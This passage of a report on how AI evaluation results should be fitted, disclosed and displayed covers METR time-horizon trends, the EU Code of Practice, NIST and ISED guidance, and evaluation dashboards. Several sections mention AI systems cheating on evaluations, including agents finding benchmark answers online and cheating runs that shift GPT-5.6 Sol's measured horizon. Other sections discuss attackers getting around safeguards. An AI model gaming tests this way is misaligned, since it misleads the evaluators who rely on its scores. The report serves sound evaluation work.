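METR defends the exponential trend with a comparison from its original paper. Two alternatives fitted the systems released up to early 2025 poorly: a linear trend, in which the horizon grows by the same number of minutes each year, and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. The exponential had an R² of at least 0.96. Kwa and colleagues did not try to estimate when growth might level off, because the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. They also avoided curves with more parameters, which could easily overfit data from twelve frontier systems.

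METR's time horizons span such a wide range that an R² of 0.96 still allows a typical error around the fitted line of about 0.6 doublings, or a factor of 1.5. That is enough to hide a slight curve in the trend.

Moss tried four trajectories that bend gently or not at all, using an item-response model fitted to METR's newer data. They describe the growth of ability, which corresponds roughly to the logarithm of the horizon. A linear trajectory therefore means steady exponential growth in the horizon, a quadratic one means accelerating growth, and a saturating one eventually reaches a ceiling. The fourth, a power law, can bend either way. All four fitted about equally well on a score for predicting held-out results, but they gave different dates:

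| Trajectory of ability | 50% horizon of one month | 50% horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

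The linear and quadratic dates are ten months apart for the first threshold and more than two and a half years apart for the second. The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, and each assumes its trajectory is right. Moss also thinks the intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exact. A chart with only the linear trajectory and its interval would leave out the main source of disagreement.

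A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that the more sharply curved trajectories would probably fit the early systems badly. Moss then refitted all four trajectories to the combined data, and their scores were again nearly equal. The longer record bends visibly at about the time Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none of the smooth curves follows that bend well. Moss did not try fitting a line that bends there.

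The two comparisons are compatible. METR's comparison rules out shapes very different from an exponential, while Moss's shows that the data are not enough to distinguish an exponential from its close relatives. The choice of curve makes little difference to forecasts for the next few months but a great deal over years. METR's post on limitations describes a similar problem in a forecast by the AI Futures group, where changing one setting for how fast growth accelerates moves the predicted arrival of an automated programmer between 2028 and 2050.

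### Is the exponential built in?

A more basic objection, from *How to game the METR plot*, is that the exponential trend follows "almost tautologically" from assuming a logistic curve. If so, comparing trajectories would be pointless, because the method would turn almost any progress into an exponential.

The METR employee who replied, speaking personally, had shown that the trend still appears with a different success curve. The employee also offered another explanation for the trend, which is that task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and AI systems' overall scores have improved at a roughly steady rate. The tasks range from about one second to 30 hours, or nearly 17 doublings. If they were spread exactly evenly on that scale, each extra 6 percentage points in the overall score would add about one doubling to the horizon. A gain of 6 points every seven months would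 then double the horizon about every seven months.

Figures from another commenter roughly fit this. GPT-5 scored 70% overall and Opus 4.5 scored 75%. The rule predicts that the horizon would grow by a factor of 1.8, and METR's estimates at the time, 138 and 289 minutes, differ by a factor of 2.1. The commenter worries that a sceptic could plot the scores instead and describe the same year's progress as modest.

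The even spread of tasks explains why the score and the horizon move together, but it doesn't create the horizons. An AI system that passes half of all four-hour tasks has a horizon of about four hours whether the suite contains ten one-minute tasks or a hundred. The method also doesn't determine how fast horizons grow. METR fits each system's curve without using its release date, so if scores had stalled for a year, the horizon would have stalled too. The critic similarly suggested that months without progress would have broken the trend.

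The rest of the objection concerns the choice of scale. METR measures ability by the time that tasks take humans, and a gain from 66% to 75% looks far more dramatic in minutes than in percentage points. One of METR's researchers defends this choice by arguing that a complex task naturally breaks down into several simpler ones, so each step up in complexity multiplies the time. The argument is plausible, but readers cannot test it from the trend chart. Printing the overall scores beside the horizons would let them judge both descriptions.

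### When new systems leave the line

The UK AI Security Institute tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI systems can complete, as described in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). It first estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, or grew 2.8-fold a year, and later revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Two newer systems then exceeded both trends, but the institute was cautious about calling this a new trend.

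Two results above an earlier trend line are too few to show that progress has sped up, because a straight line passes exactly through any two points and leaves no residuals to check it with. The high results could come from measurement error, a single jump in ability or a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Results from later systems would help distinguish these explanations. They should fall back towards the old line if the cause was error, run parallel to it at a higher level after a single jump, and pull further away if progress has sped up.

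A new result departs from the trend if it falls outside the prediction interval, not merely outside the narrower confidence band around the line. With typical errors of 0.6 doublings, a 95% prediction interval for the next system would extend at least a factor of 2.3 above and below the line, so a system with twice the expected horizon would still fall within it. Evaluators should draw this interval before the result arrives, because it is easy to find reasons afterwards why a surprising result was expected.

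### Marking the edge of the data

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A system's horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to half, so an evaluator needs both shorter and longer tasks to estimate it. METR's longest task takes 30 hours, which is nearly five doublings above a one-hour horizon but less than one doubling above a 16-hour horizon.

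That region also has few tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take eight hours or more, and five of those, the RE-Bench tasks, are all rated at exactly eight. METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes the shortage of long tasks as a problem that its work on new evaluations has to address.

All three one-year forecasts in the table above exceed 16 hours, so METR's current suite could not reliably show which of them was right, even if METR tested an AI system on the exact date.

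A chart can mark the measurement limit with a horizontal line at 16 hours and shading above it. A horizon beyond the limit should appear as an arrow pointing up from the line, because a dot at 40 hours would look as well measured as a dot at 40 minutes. An interval that crosses the limit can fade above it.

When a system's value is known only to be above 16 hours, entering it in the trend as exactly 16 would make growth look too slow, and dropping it would remove the strongest result. Censored regression, a method from survival studies, fits the trend using only the fact that the value is above 16 hours. The fit still depends on the assumed shape of the trend, so the chart should show how many points were treated this way.

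Longer tasks may also change what the trend means. Nguyen and Fithian sketch how the relationship between human time and difficulty might continue beyond the current task suite, with new flat stretches, where difficulty rises little as human time increases, and new steep ones, where it rises quickly. A small gain in ability would produce a large jump in the horizon on a flat stretch, while on a steep one the horizon might barely move even though AI systems were improving as fast as before.

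### Drawing the trend chart

The main chart should show every measured AI system with its own interval, and use colour or shape to distinguish the systems used to fit the line from those left out. Points from different task suites also need different marks. METR's January charts do this well, with old estimates in grey, new ones in blue, and both colours on the three early points that the two trends share.

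If a reasonable analyst might choose any of several trend lines, the chart should show them all through the points. For METR, these could be the lines starting in 2019, 2023 and 2024, plus one accelerating curve. Each label should give the start date, the doubling time and the number of systems used in the fit. More than four or five lines would be hard to follow, so the rest can go in the small chart of start dates.

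Each line should be solid only across the dates and task lengths that the data cover. Beyond that it should be dashed, with a prediction interval that widens with distance. The White House's cubic fit to Covid-19 deaths shows the risk of extending a curve past the data without a reason to expect it to hold. The chart should also include a note that the interval assumes the trend continues. Kwa and colleagues' 80% interval for the arrival of AI that can complete tasks that take people a month spans about two years, but they attribute most of their real uncertainty to future changes in the trend and to differences between their tasks and real work.

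Old forecasts should stay on the chart as thin lines, each labelled with its date. In early 2026, when Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon at about five hours, METR's Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for the end of the year. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that the long-run trend would have implied a little less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. METR added Opus 4.6 to its results page on 20 February 2026, and even after the regularization fix in March, the model's horizon was about 12 hours.

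If an evaluator replaces the old trend line with one fitted to the new points, the chart will always appear to have predicted the latest results. For the UK institute's cyber series, keeping the 8-month and 4.7-month lines on the chart with the two newest systems would show that both forecasts were too slow, which would help readers decide how much to trust a third.

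## What must a safety report disclose, and what do developers publish?

Readers can check a fitted curve or trend line only if they can see the results behind it. Under the European Union's rules for the most advanced AI systems, developers send most of those results to a regulator, and the public gets a summary. Advice from other governments is more specific about statistics, but it is voluntary.

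### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act legally requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI systems to evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the systems secure. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet these duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can sign the code or demonstrate compliance by other means, and enforcement begins on 2 August 2026.

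CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that a developer who follows the Code complies with the Act. But the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The two statements are consistent if regulators can drop the presumption when they find evidence against it.

Before releasing an AI system, a signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these systems. The report must include:

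- all evaluation results that are relevant to understanding the systemic risks
- the tasks, the scoring method and the steps taken to bring out the system's full abilities
- comparisons with human performance where they apply, and between versions of the system and test settings
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk
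- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the system's abilities fully brought out

The word "all" matters most here because it rules out omissions like the one in the Challenger plot, which left out the undamaged flights. The requirement to explain scoring is also valuable because METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating.

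The Code is weaker on statistics and does not explicitly require developers to report the number of runs or an interval. Its glossary mentions large enough samples and tests of statistical significance, but only as examples of how a developer might show that an evaluation is sound. A developer may also express the final risk estimate as a single word, such as "moderate". The AI Office would still receive the results behind that word, but someone who saw only the estimate would learn less than they would from a time horizon.

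Five random samples are enough to show what a typical run looks like, and random selection stops the developer from choosing flattering ones. But five are too few to find uncommon faults reliably. If an AI system cheated in 10% of its runs, five random runs would contain no cheating 59% of the time. The system would have to cheat in about 45% of its runs for five samples to have a 95% chance of including a case. The AI Office can ask for a larger random sample, and it probably should for any evaluation that affects a release decision.

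#### Forecasts and exemptions

The Code's rules on forecasts come closest to regulating fitted trends. Signatories must estimate when they will have an AI system that passes the highest risk level any of their systems has reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must justify it and state their assumptions and uncertainties. The Code does not explicitly require them to show the data points behind a trend line, or its residuals. A developer could therefore submit a range of dates from a straight-line fit without showing that the latest systems lie well above the line.

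Under another rule, developers should keep a safety margin that accounts for, among other things, the past accuracy of similar assessments. Developers can do this properly only if they save their old forecasts and compare them with what happened.

Sample size matters most in an exemption for systems that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. A developer that qualifies for every risk can skip both the outside evaluation and the public summary. To qualify, the new system must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". Suppose the new system can answer 65% of a certain kind of question and the earlier one 60%. On a test with 200 of these questions, the new system would score no higher than the earlier one about 16% of the time, if their results were independent. Qualifying by luck is less likely than that because the new system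 must meet this condition on every relevant benchmark and the developer must add a margin for measurement error, but the Code sets no minimum number of questions.

#### What the public sees

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. A signatory must publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary needs only a high-level description of the results, and the signatory can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. A signatory could therefore send the AI Office the result of every run and tell the public only that the risk was acceptable.

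### Advice on statistics

In January 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, introduced a draft guide to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST invited comments on the guide, AI 800-2, until the end of March. The voluntary guide covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results.

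The other document, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues), is a finished report that NIST published in February 2026. It distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on all the similar questions the benchmark might have contained. Reports often give one percentage without stating which accuracy it measures.

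Suppose an AI system always answers the same 80 of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly and always fails the other 20. Its accuracy on that benchmark is exactly 80%, but its accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be from 71% to 87%. A second system that correctly answers the same 80 questions and five more is certainly better on this benchmark. But if the two systems were equally good at such questions in general, one of them would get all five of the questions on which they differ right one time in 16, so the result is weak evidence that the second system is better in general.

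The usual formula gives an interval for accuracy on similar questions, which is too wide if a report presents it as the uncertainty about accuracy on the benchmark itself. NIST shows this with a set of graduate-level science questions. It therefore wants evaluators to name the quantity they are estimating and disclose the assumptions of their statistical model. For a time horizon, a report would state that METR's curve is based on the assumption that success falls smoothly with task length, and that the interval applies to similar tasks, not only the 228 in the suite.

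Canada's guidance is more direct about uncertainty. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the country's industry department, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. It also asks evaluators to disclose:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents
- the metric, with the formula or code that computes it
- the prompt and version of any AI judge, or the instructions given to human graders
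- how far people checked automated scores
- the version and settings of the AI system
- the evaluator's relationship with the developer

However, the guidance misinterprets intervals. For an AI system that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, ISED gives an interval of 74% to 89% and describes it as the range of scores to expect from another set of similar questions. Hullman and colleagues pointed out this common misreading. The score from a repeat test of the same size falls inside the first interval only about 83% of the time.

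ISED belongs to an international network of government bodies that test AI systems. The network's guide to automated evaluations, NAAIMES (2026), does not cover how to interpret results or how to test an AI system's safeguards by attacking them. It also leaves out AI agents, although many of its practices apply to them, and refers readers to other documents, including NIST's draft. Time horizons come from agent tests and depend heavily on interpretation, so the guide offers little help with them.

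The academic paper *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader checklist, based on a review of 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. It recommends that evaluators justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations for both the test and its circumstances, such as who paid for it and how much access the evaluators had.

| Instrument | Force | Results and outputs | Uncertainty and assumptions |
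|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Developers must evaluate their systems | Developers can follow the Code or comply another way |
| EU Code: report to the AI Office | Optional, but a commitment for signatories | All relevant results, scoring methods and at least five random samples per evaluation | Sample size and significance are examples of good practice |
| EU Code: public summary | As above, and only where necessary | High-level description | No specific requirement |
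| NIST AI 800-3 | Advice | The kind of accuracy the evaluator is estimating | Assumptions of the statistical model |
| ISED guidance | Advice | Metrics, scoring methods and system settings | Intervals for almost all evaluations |
| Audit Cards | Researchers' proposal | Scope, methods and access | Justifications, assumptions and limitations |

No row in the table includes both a binding duty and a specific statistical requirement. The Commission could narrow this gap without new legislation by asking signatories to include in the Model Report the number of tasks, the number of runs and an interval for each result.

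### What evaluation reports have included

Staufer and colleagues also scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025. Thirteen came from developers and seven from outside evaluators. Each report received 2 points for covering an item comprehensively, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for leaving it out. The scores give these counts:

| Item | Comprehensive | Minimal | Absent |
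|---|---|---|---|
| Justifications for choices | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| Assumptions | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Limitations | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Who the evaluators were | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| What they tested | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| How they tested it | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| Access and resources | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| How evaluators were chosen and paid | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| Review and communication | 4 | 14 | 2 |

Every report described its methods, but only three did so comprehensively. No report fully covered its assumptions, the item that matters most for fitted models. Reports from the same company also varied. Four Google DeepMind documents had average scores between 0.56 and 1.44, so a developer that gives full details in one report may omit them from the next.

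None of the seven reports from outside evaluators explained how the evaluators were chosen or paid, so readers had little basis for judging whether the evaluators were independent. The only three reports that mentioned selection or payment came from developers.

The scores measure how fully a report describes its evaluation, not how well the evaluators carried it out. Evaluators get full marks for review if they admit that nobody reviewed the work and explain why. The researchers chose the 20 reports by hand, so the counts don't show how common each omission is across the industry. The general score for methods doesn't show how many reports gave the number of runs or an interval.

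### Results before and after safeguards

A low score on a dangerous task can mean that an AI system lacks the ability or that it refuses to help. Suppose system P can complete 90% of a set of harmful tasks but agrees to only 3% of them, while system Q agrees to all of them but can complete only 3%. With safeguards on, both complete about 3%. If an attacker finds a way around the safeguards, P's rate rises to 90% and Q's stays at 3%.

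Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should therefore publish results from both before and after they add safeguards. They found that most developers published only one or neither:

- OpenAI published both for o1, but had not yet done so for o3.
- Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term, and gave no results with safeguards.
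- Google published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5.
- Meta wrote that it had detected no meaningful increase in what malicious users could do with Llama 3.1, and gave no scores.
- Alibaba published basic results with safeguards for Qwen-2.5, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluations for R1.

Bowen and colleagues then ran their own tests on four AI systems. They measured knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. They also rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and counted how often each system complied.

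| AI system | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

The two columns together show that GPT-4o had both the knowledge and weak refusals. Knowledge scores alone would make o1 and GPT-4o look equally dangerous, and compliance rates alone would make o1 look like Gemini 1.5 Pro. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so the harmless questions were only a proxy. Answering questions about chemistry is also much easier than making a weapon.

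Bowen and colleagues also suggest that developers should at least disclose whether a system exceeds a danger threshold set in advance. This disclosure alone doesn't show how close the system came. Under their paper's illustrative threshold of 60%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 55% and a system at 10% would both be "below threshold". If the test had 400 questions, the 95% confidence interval around 55% would run from about 50% to 60%, just reaching the threshold. A raw score with its interval would show this, and Bowen and colleagues recommend that developers consider publishing raw scores as well.

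Developers should also report the number of attempts behind a compliance rate. ISED distinguishes tests of a single request from tests that ask the same question in hundreds of different ways. A system that complies with 1% of attempts would have a 95% chance of complying at least once in 300 attempts, if the attempts were independent. Repeated attempts usually aren't independent, so developers should measure the result of persistent attacks directly instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate.

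Both reviews cover older AI systems. Neither includes the system cards (the reports developers publish with a new system) for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, so some developers may now publish more than the reviews found.

#### An entry with the missing facts

A complete disclosure need not be long. For an invented cybersecurity test, a system card could print this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tasks and runs | 10 unrelated tasks, 5 runs each |
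| Passes without safeguards | 31 of 50 (62%) |
| 95% interval | about 31% to 93%, treating tasks as the sample |
| Results per task | 5 always passed, 3 passed in 2 of 5 runs, 2 never passed |
| Scoring | Hidden tests; cheating counts as failure |
| Passes with safeguards | 2 of 50 (4%), both at the same task |

A reader who saw only "31 of 50" might treat the runs as independent and calculate an interval of 48% to 74%, which is much too narrow. The last row suggests the safeguards may have a gap on one task, which the 4% figure would not show. The table also gives no information about how to carry out an attack.

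### Hazardous details

Evaluators have good reasons to keep some material private. A test of whether an AI system can help someone make a chemical weapon may need questions with detailed correct answers, and publishing those answers would help people trying to make one. ISED gives a similar warning about successful attacks on safeguards, because a full record would serve as instructions for repeating them.

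It recommends describing how the evaluators created and checked the questions, and perhaps including invented examples. Evaluators can share the full material with vetted recipients who need it, such as the developer or a government institute. ISED distinguishes between what the public, trusted bodies and developers should receive, so a detail too dangerous for a public report may still be available to someone who can check it.

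Evaluators can also publish results for each task under a code name. Rows such as "Task 17, family C, 3 passes in 5 runs" let a reader refit the curve and check how much the result depends on one family of tasks. The code names should not reveal which step of making a weapon a task covers, because a list of the steps where an AI system helps most could help an attacker.

If even coded results are too sensitive to publish, evaluators can combine them into broader groups. Grouping can hide misfit, which nearly disappeared from system B's results with three wide bins. Evaluators should choose the groups before seeing the results and print the number of tasks and runs in each.

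### Test contamination

Published test questions can end up in the training data of later AI systems, which may then score well from memory. Evaluators sometimes add a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that helps them detect this, but ISED warns that it is difficult to keep public material out of training sets. Developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training. ISED therefore thinks evaluators need to withhold a large share of a test to reduce the risk substantially, though how large is still under debate.

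Contamination is a reason to withhold questions, answers and transcripts, but not pass and fail counts, because an AI system can't learn to solve a task from "3 passes in 5 runs". METR publishes results for its whole suite, even though only about 15% of the tasks are public. Nguyen and Fithian used those results to find the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

Results for individual questions can also reveal problems with the test that an overall score would not show. When NIST estimated how hard each question in its science benchmark was for 22 AI systems, the estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned. Either people and AI systems find different questions hard, or some of the labels are wrong.

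A private set of questions also helps detect contamination. Suppose an AI system answers 85% of 300 public questions correctly and 70% of 300 private ones. If the questions are unrelated to one another, a 15-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the private questions might be harder. The evaluator can check this by testing an older AI system that finished training before the public questions appeared. If that system shows the same gap, the private questions are probably harder, but if it shows no gap, contamination becomes more likely.

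Someone other than the developer can also hold and run the test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a US programme that tests AI systems on data their developers have not seen. The programme begins with systems that process both images and text. A blind test keeps the questions from developers, but readers still depend on the body running it to publish enough of the results.

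### Commercial confidentiality

Developers may not want competitors to learn how they built an AI system or what tools they used to get the best performance from it. The European Commission's Code lets them remove this information from the public summary, but the AI Office still receives it under the AI Act's confidentiality rules.

This is a reasonable ground for withholding training methods and perhaps the details of a test harness, but not the number of runs or an uncertainty interval, which reveal almost nothing about how the system works. The case is less clear for results on individual tasks, which could show competitors where a system is weak, though using code names for the tasks would remove much of that risk.

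Staufer and colleagues point to redaction as a simple way to protect sensitive information. A redacted report is better than a rewritten summary if it leaves the gaps visible. For example, a developer could state that it ran 14 evaluations, published 11 and withheld three because of hazardous content. Readers would then know what to ask about. Readers of Thiokol's charts would have known too if the charts had been labeled as covering two of 24 flights.

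Outside reviewers can check material that isn't public. Under the Code, signatories must normally arrange for qualified independent evaluators to test a new system, unless it qualifies for the exemption or they can't find any despite searching early. After release, unless the system is exempt, they must also give independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards. If these evaluators follow the developer's disclosure rules, the developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

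A reviewer who has the full results could briefly report whether the published counts match the original runs, whether someone else fitting the data gets the same curve, and whether the developer left out an evaluation that would change the conclusion. Readers could then rely on a fitted number without seeing the tasks, provided the reviewer also discloses who chose and paid them.

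## How should an evaluation dashboard be designed?

METR's results page for its time horizons lets readers see the task results behind the headline figure without downloading anything. One chart shows a single AI system at a time, with a point for each task, coloured by success rate, and the system's logistic curve. Hovering over a point shows its details, and the arrow keys step from one system to the next. With 228 tasks in the suite, many points would overlap, so a jittered view moves them slightly apart. Tasks with more weight in the fit have larger points in the exact view and more opaque points in the jittered view.

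The page also links to the raw data and analysis code, and provides the original measurements alongside the current ones. A dated log of additions and corrections goes back to March 2025. The entry for the regularization mistake is a single sentence that doesn't give the old or new values, so someone who had cited an earlier horizon would learn that it might have changed, but not by how much.

The fitted curve has no uncertainty interval. There is a note about this under the chart, but the line still looks as certain at 12 hours, where there are few tasks, as at five minutes, where there are many. METR already refits the curve to each bootstrap resample, so it could draw 50 of those curves faintly behind the main one. They would spread apart where there are few tasks. But they would all be logistic curves, so they could not show that a logistic curve is the wrong shape for the data.

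A reader can go from this page's headline to a task's success rate, and can find the result of each run in the data file. The page doesn't link to the transcripts.

### From a published score to a single run

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe a site that gathers scores published by many organisations. To decide what should accompany a score, they screened 748 papers, kept 52 and extracted 730 recommendations. The resulting schema has 28 fields. In June 2026 the site covered 5,816 AI systems, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

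Each score has an address with up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite index, a benchmark, a part of the benchmark and a metric. A claim that GPT-5 scores 99.4% on "MATH" turns out to concern accuracy on the advanced problems of one version, MATH-500, as reported in one company's index. The address ends at a reported score, not at a run, but the site also shows what is missing around it:

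- The reproducibility flag appears when a result lacks the settings for randomness or maximum output length. Tests of agents need three more fields.
- The completeness score is the share of the 28 fields that a benchmark's record fills.
- The provenance label shows whether the developer or someone else reported the result.
- The comparability flag appears when reported scores differ by more than 5% of the metric's range.

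About 96.5% of results lacked at least one reproducibility field, and the median benchmark had a completeness score of 10.7%. Only 1.8% of the pairs of AI system and benchmark had results from more than one kind of party. The comparability flag appeared in 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric.

As Reuel and colleagues acknowledge, the 5% threshold ignores sampling error. If two organisations each test the same system on their own 100 questions, and its true success rate is 60%, their scores will differ by more than 5 points about 43% of the time by chance. With 10,000 questions each, a 4-point gap would almost certainly be real, but the site would not flag it. Dividing the gap by its standard error would fix both problems, if the sources reported how many questions they used.

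Some flags may also appear because the site treats different systems or benchmarks as the same one. In the paper's example of disagreement, one organisation reports that Llama 3.2 scores 20.9% on MMLU-Pro and another reports 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so these could be scores for two different systems. In a check of 200 system names and 200 benchmark names, the site's software correctly matched 98.3% of the systems but only 77.4% of the benchmarks.

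According to Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025), Epoch stores the prompt, answer and score for every question in the benchmarks it runs itself, and anyone who solves a CAPTCHA can read them. The CAPTCHA keeps out programs that might copy the questions into training data. Epoch had linked each result internally to the exact version of the code, but at that time the public copies of the code might differ slightly.

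Its page *METR Time Horizons* republishes figures from elsewhere and shows how copied information can be wrong or out of date. According to the summary, a system's value depends on the longest task it can complete, but the method section below correctly describes the value as the 50% point on a logistic curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet occasionally passed eight-hour tasks, so the summary's description would give it a value of eight hours instead of about one. The page also still mentions about eight runs per task, although METR now does six.

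Epoch displays its records with Inspect, the open-source evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). UK AISI's *Log Viewer* describes how a reader opens a summary, picks one run, and sees each message, the extracted answer and the reason for the score. Sorting by question puts repeated runs side by side, which helps explain why some passed and others failed. Filtering for failures can expose a faulty scoring program, such as one that treats "1,242" and "1242.00" as different answers. One command packages the viewer and its logs so they can be published on an ordinary website.

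A companion package connects charts to those logs. UK AISI's *Inspect Viz* describes interactive plots with links to the transcripts, and according to Meridian Labs' documentation, a link can lead to a whole evaluation, a run, a message or a single event. Meridian Labs' *Scores by Model* shows 95% intervals by default, but the links are optional, so an evaluator in a hurry will publish the intervals and may leave out the transcripts.

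### What transcripts revealed on one leaderboard

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) publishes the full record of its runs. The paper reports 21,730 runs of nine AI systems on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. The transcripts contain 2.5 billion tokens, too many for anyone to read, so the team used a language model to search a sample for particular behaviours and checked some of its findings by hand.

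The search uncovered problems that were not visible in the scores. In eight cases on a test of web research, an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. On three benchmarks, about 40% of failed tasks involved an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, so some failures may reflect the test setup more than the AI system. One agent program's worked examples included actual test questions, so Kapoor and colleagues had to exclude its evaluations, which they had already paid for.

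The leaderboard is less informative about uncertainty. Most results come from a single run of each benchmark because repeat runs would have cost too much. A column note in Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Medium* defines "confidence intervals" as the lowest and highest scores across runs, where there are several. That range grows as runs are added, whereas a confidence interval should shrink. With two runs, the range contains the median of the possible scores only about half the time.

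In Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Hard*, DeepSeek R1 scores 4.45%, plus or minus 2.22 points, from two runs. Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 4.44% from one run, with no range, so the system with less evidence looks more precisely measured. The scores move in steps of 2.22 points, which implies 45 tasks. Passing two of 45 tasks gives a Wilson interval of about 1% to 15%.

The front page of Princeton University's *HAL* handles a scoring problem well by showing Claude Opus 4.5's automatic score of 77.8% on CORE-Bench Hard beside a manually checked score of 95.5%. Readers can see at once how much the grading matters. They can also read the transcripts, but only after downloading an encrypted file and running a script to open it. Encryption protects the tasks from automated copying but puts off most casual readers.

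### A page for 40 tasks and 320 runs

Suppose an evaluator tests an AI system, E, on 40 cybersecurity tasks, running each task eight times. Half are web tasks, which involve breaking into a test website. The other half are reverse-engineering tasks, which involve working out what a program does without its source code. Each type has four tasks at each of five lengths, from 4 minutes to 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours). E passes 160 of the 320 runs.

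#### Headline

The top of the page shows a 50% time horizon of 64 minutes, with a 95% interval from about 35 minutes to 2 hours. The 80% horizon (16 minutes) and the length of the longest task appear beside it. The interval comes from a large-sample formula that treats the tasks as the sample. Treating all 320 runs as independent would give 48 to 86 minutes, which is much too narrow.

#### Curve and residuals

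The main chart plots observed success rates over the fitted curve, with faint bootstrap curves behind it. The residual panel beneath uses the same horizontal axis and has one line of points for each subject. These are the numbers in both:

| Task length (minutes) | Passes in 64 runs | Observed rate | Fitted rate | Web residual (points) | Reverse-engineering residual (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
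| 4 | 60 | 94% | 94% | +6 | −7 |
| 16 | 52 | 81% | 80% | +17 | −15 |
| 64 | 32 | 50% | 50% | +37.5 | −37.5 |
| 256 | 12 | 19% | 20% | +15 | −17 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 6% | 6% | +7 | −6 |

The data contain a planted misfit that the main chart doesn't show. The curve is within about one percentage point of the observed rate at every length, so a plot of residuals against length alone wouldn't show the misfit either. But E is far better at web tasks than at reverse engineering, and only the residual panel split by subject makes this obvious. At 64 minutes, E passed 28 of 32 web runs and 4 of 32 reverse-engineering runs.

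Chance is a poor explanation for the gap, because shuffling the subject labels among tasks of the same length would produce a gap this large about once in 26,000 tries.

Fitting a separate curve to each subject gives a horizon of about 3 hours 20 minutes for web tasks and 20 minutes for reverse engineering. Both are outside the headline interval, because that interval describes an even mixture of the two subjects. If E's developer had promised extra safeguards for any system with a horizon of at least two hours, E would appear from the headline to be below that limit, although it had reached it on web tasks.

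#### Results per task

This panel has one row per task and eight small squares per row, filled for a pass and empty for a failure. The rows are grouped by subject and then by length. Of the 64-minute tasks, the four web tasks have 8, 8, 7 and 5 passes, and the four reverse-engineering tasks have 3, 1, 0 and 0, so a reader who looked here first would also find the misfit. If the rows were sorted by length alone, the same counts would look like ordinary variation between tasks.

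A line above the rows states that E always passed 12 tasks, never passed 12 and had mixed results on 16.

#### Scoring alternatives

Reviewers found cheating in ten runs, six on 256-minute tasks and four on 1,024-minute tasks. The evaluator had decided in advance to count cheating as failure.

| Treatment of the ten runs | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (main estimate) | 64 minutes |
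| Discard | 66 minutes |
| Count as successes | 81 minutes |

Here the choice matters less than the difference between subjects. The page should still show all three values, because a reader who knows how far GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon moved would otherwise wonder whether the choice had a large effect here too.

#### Transcripts

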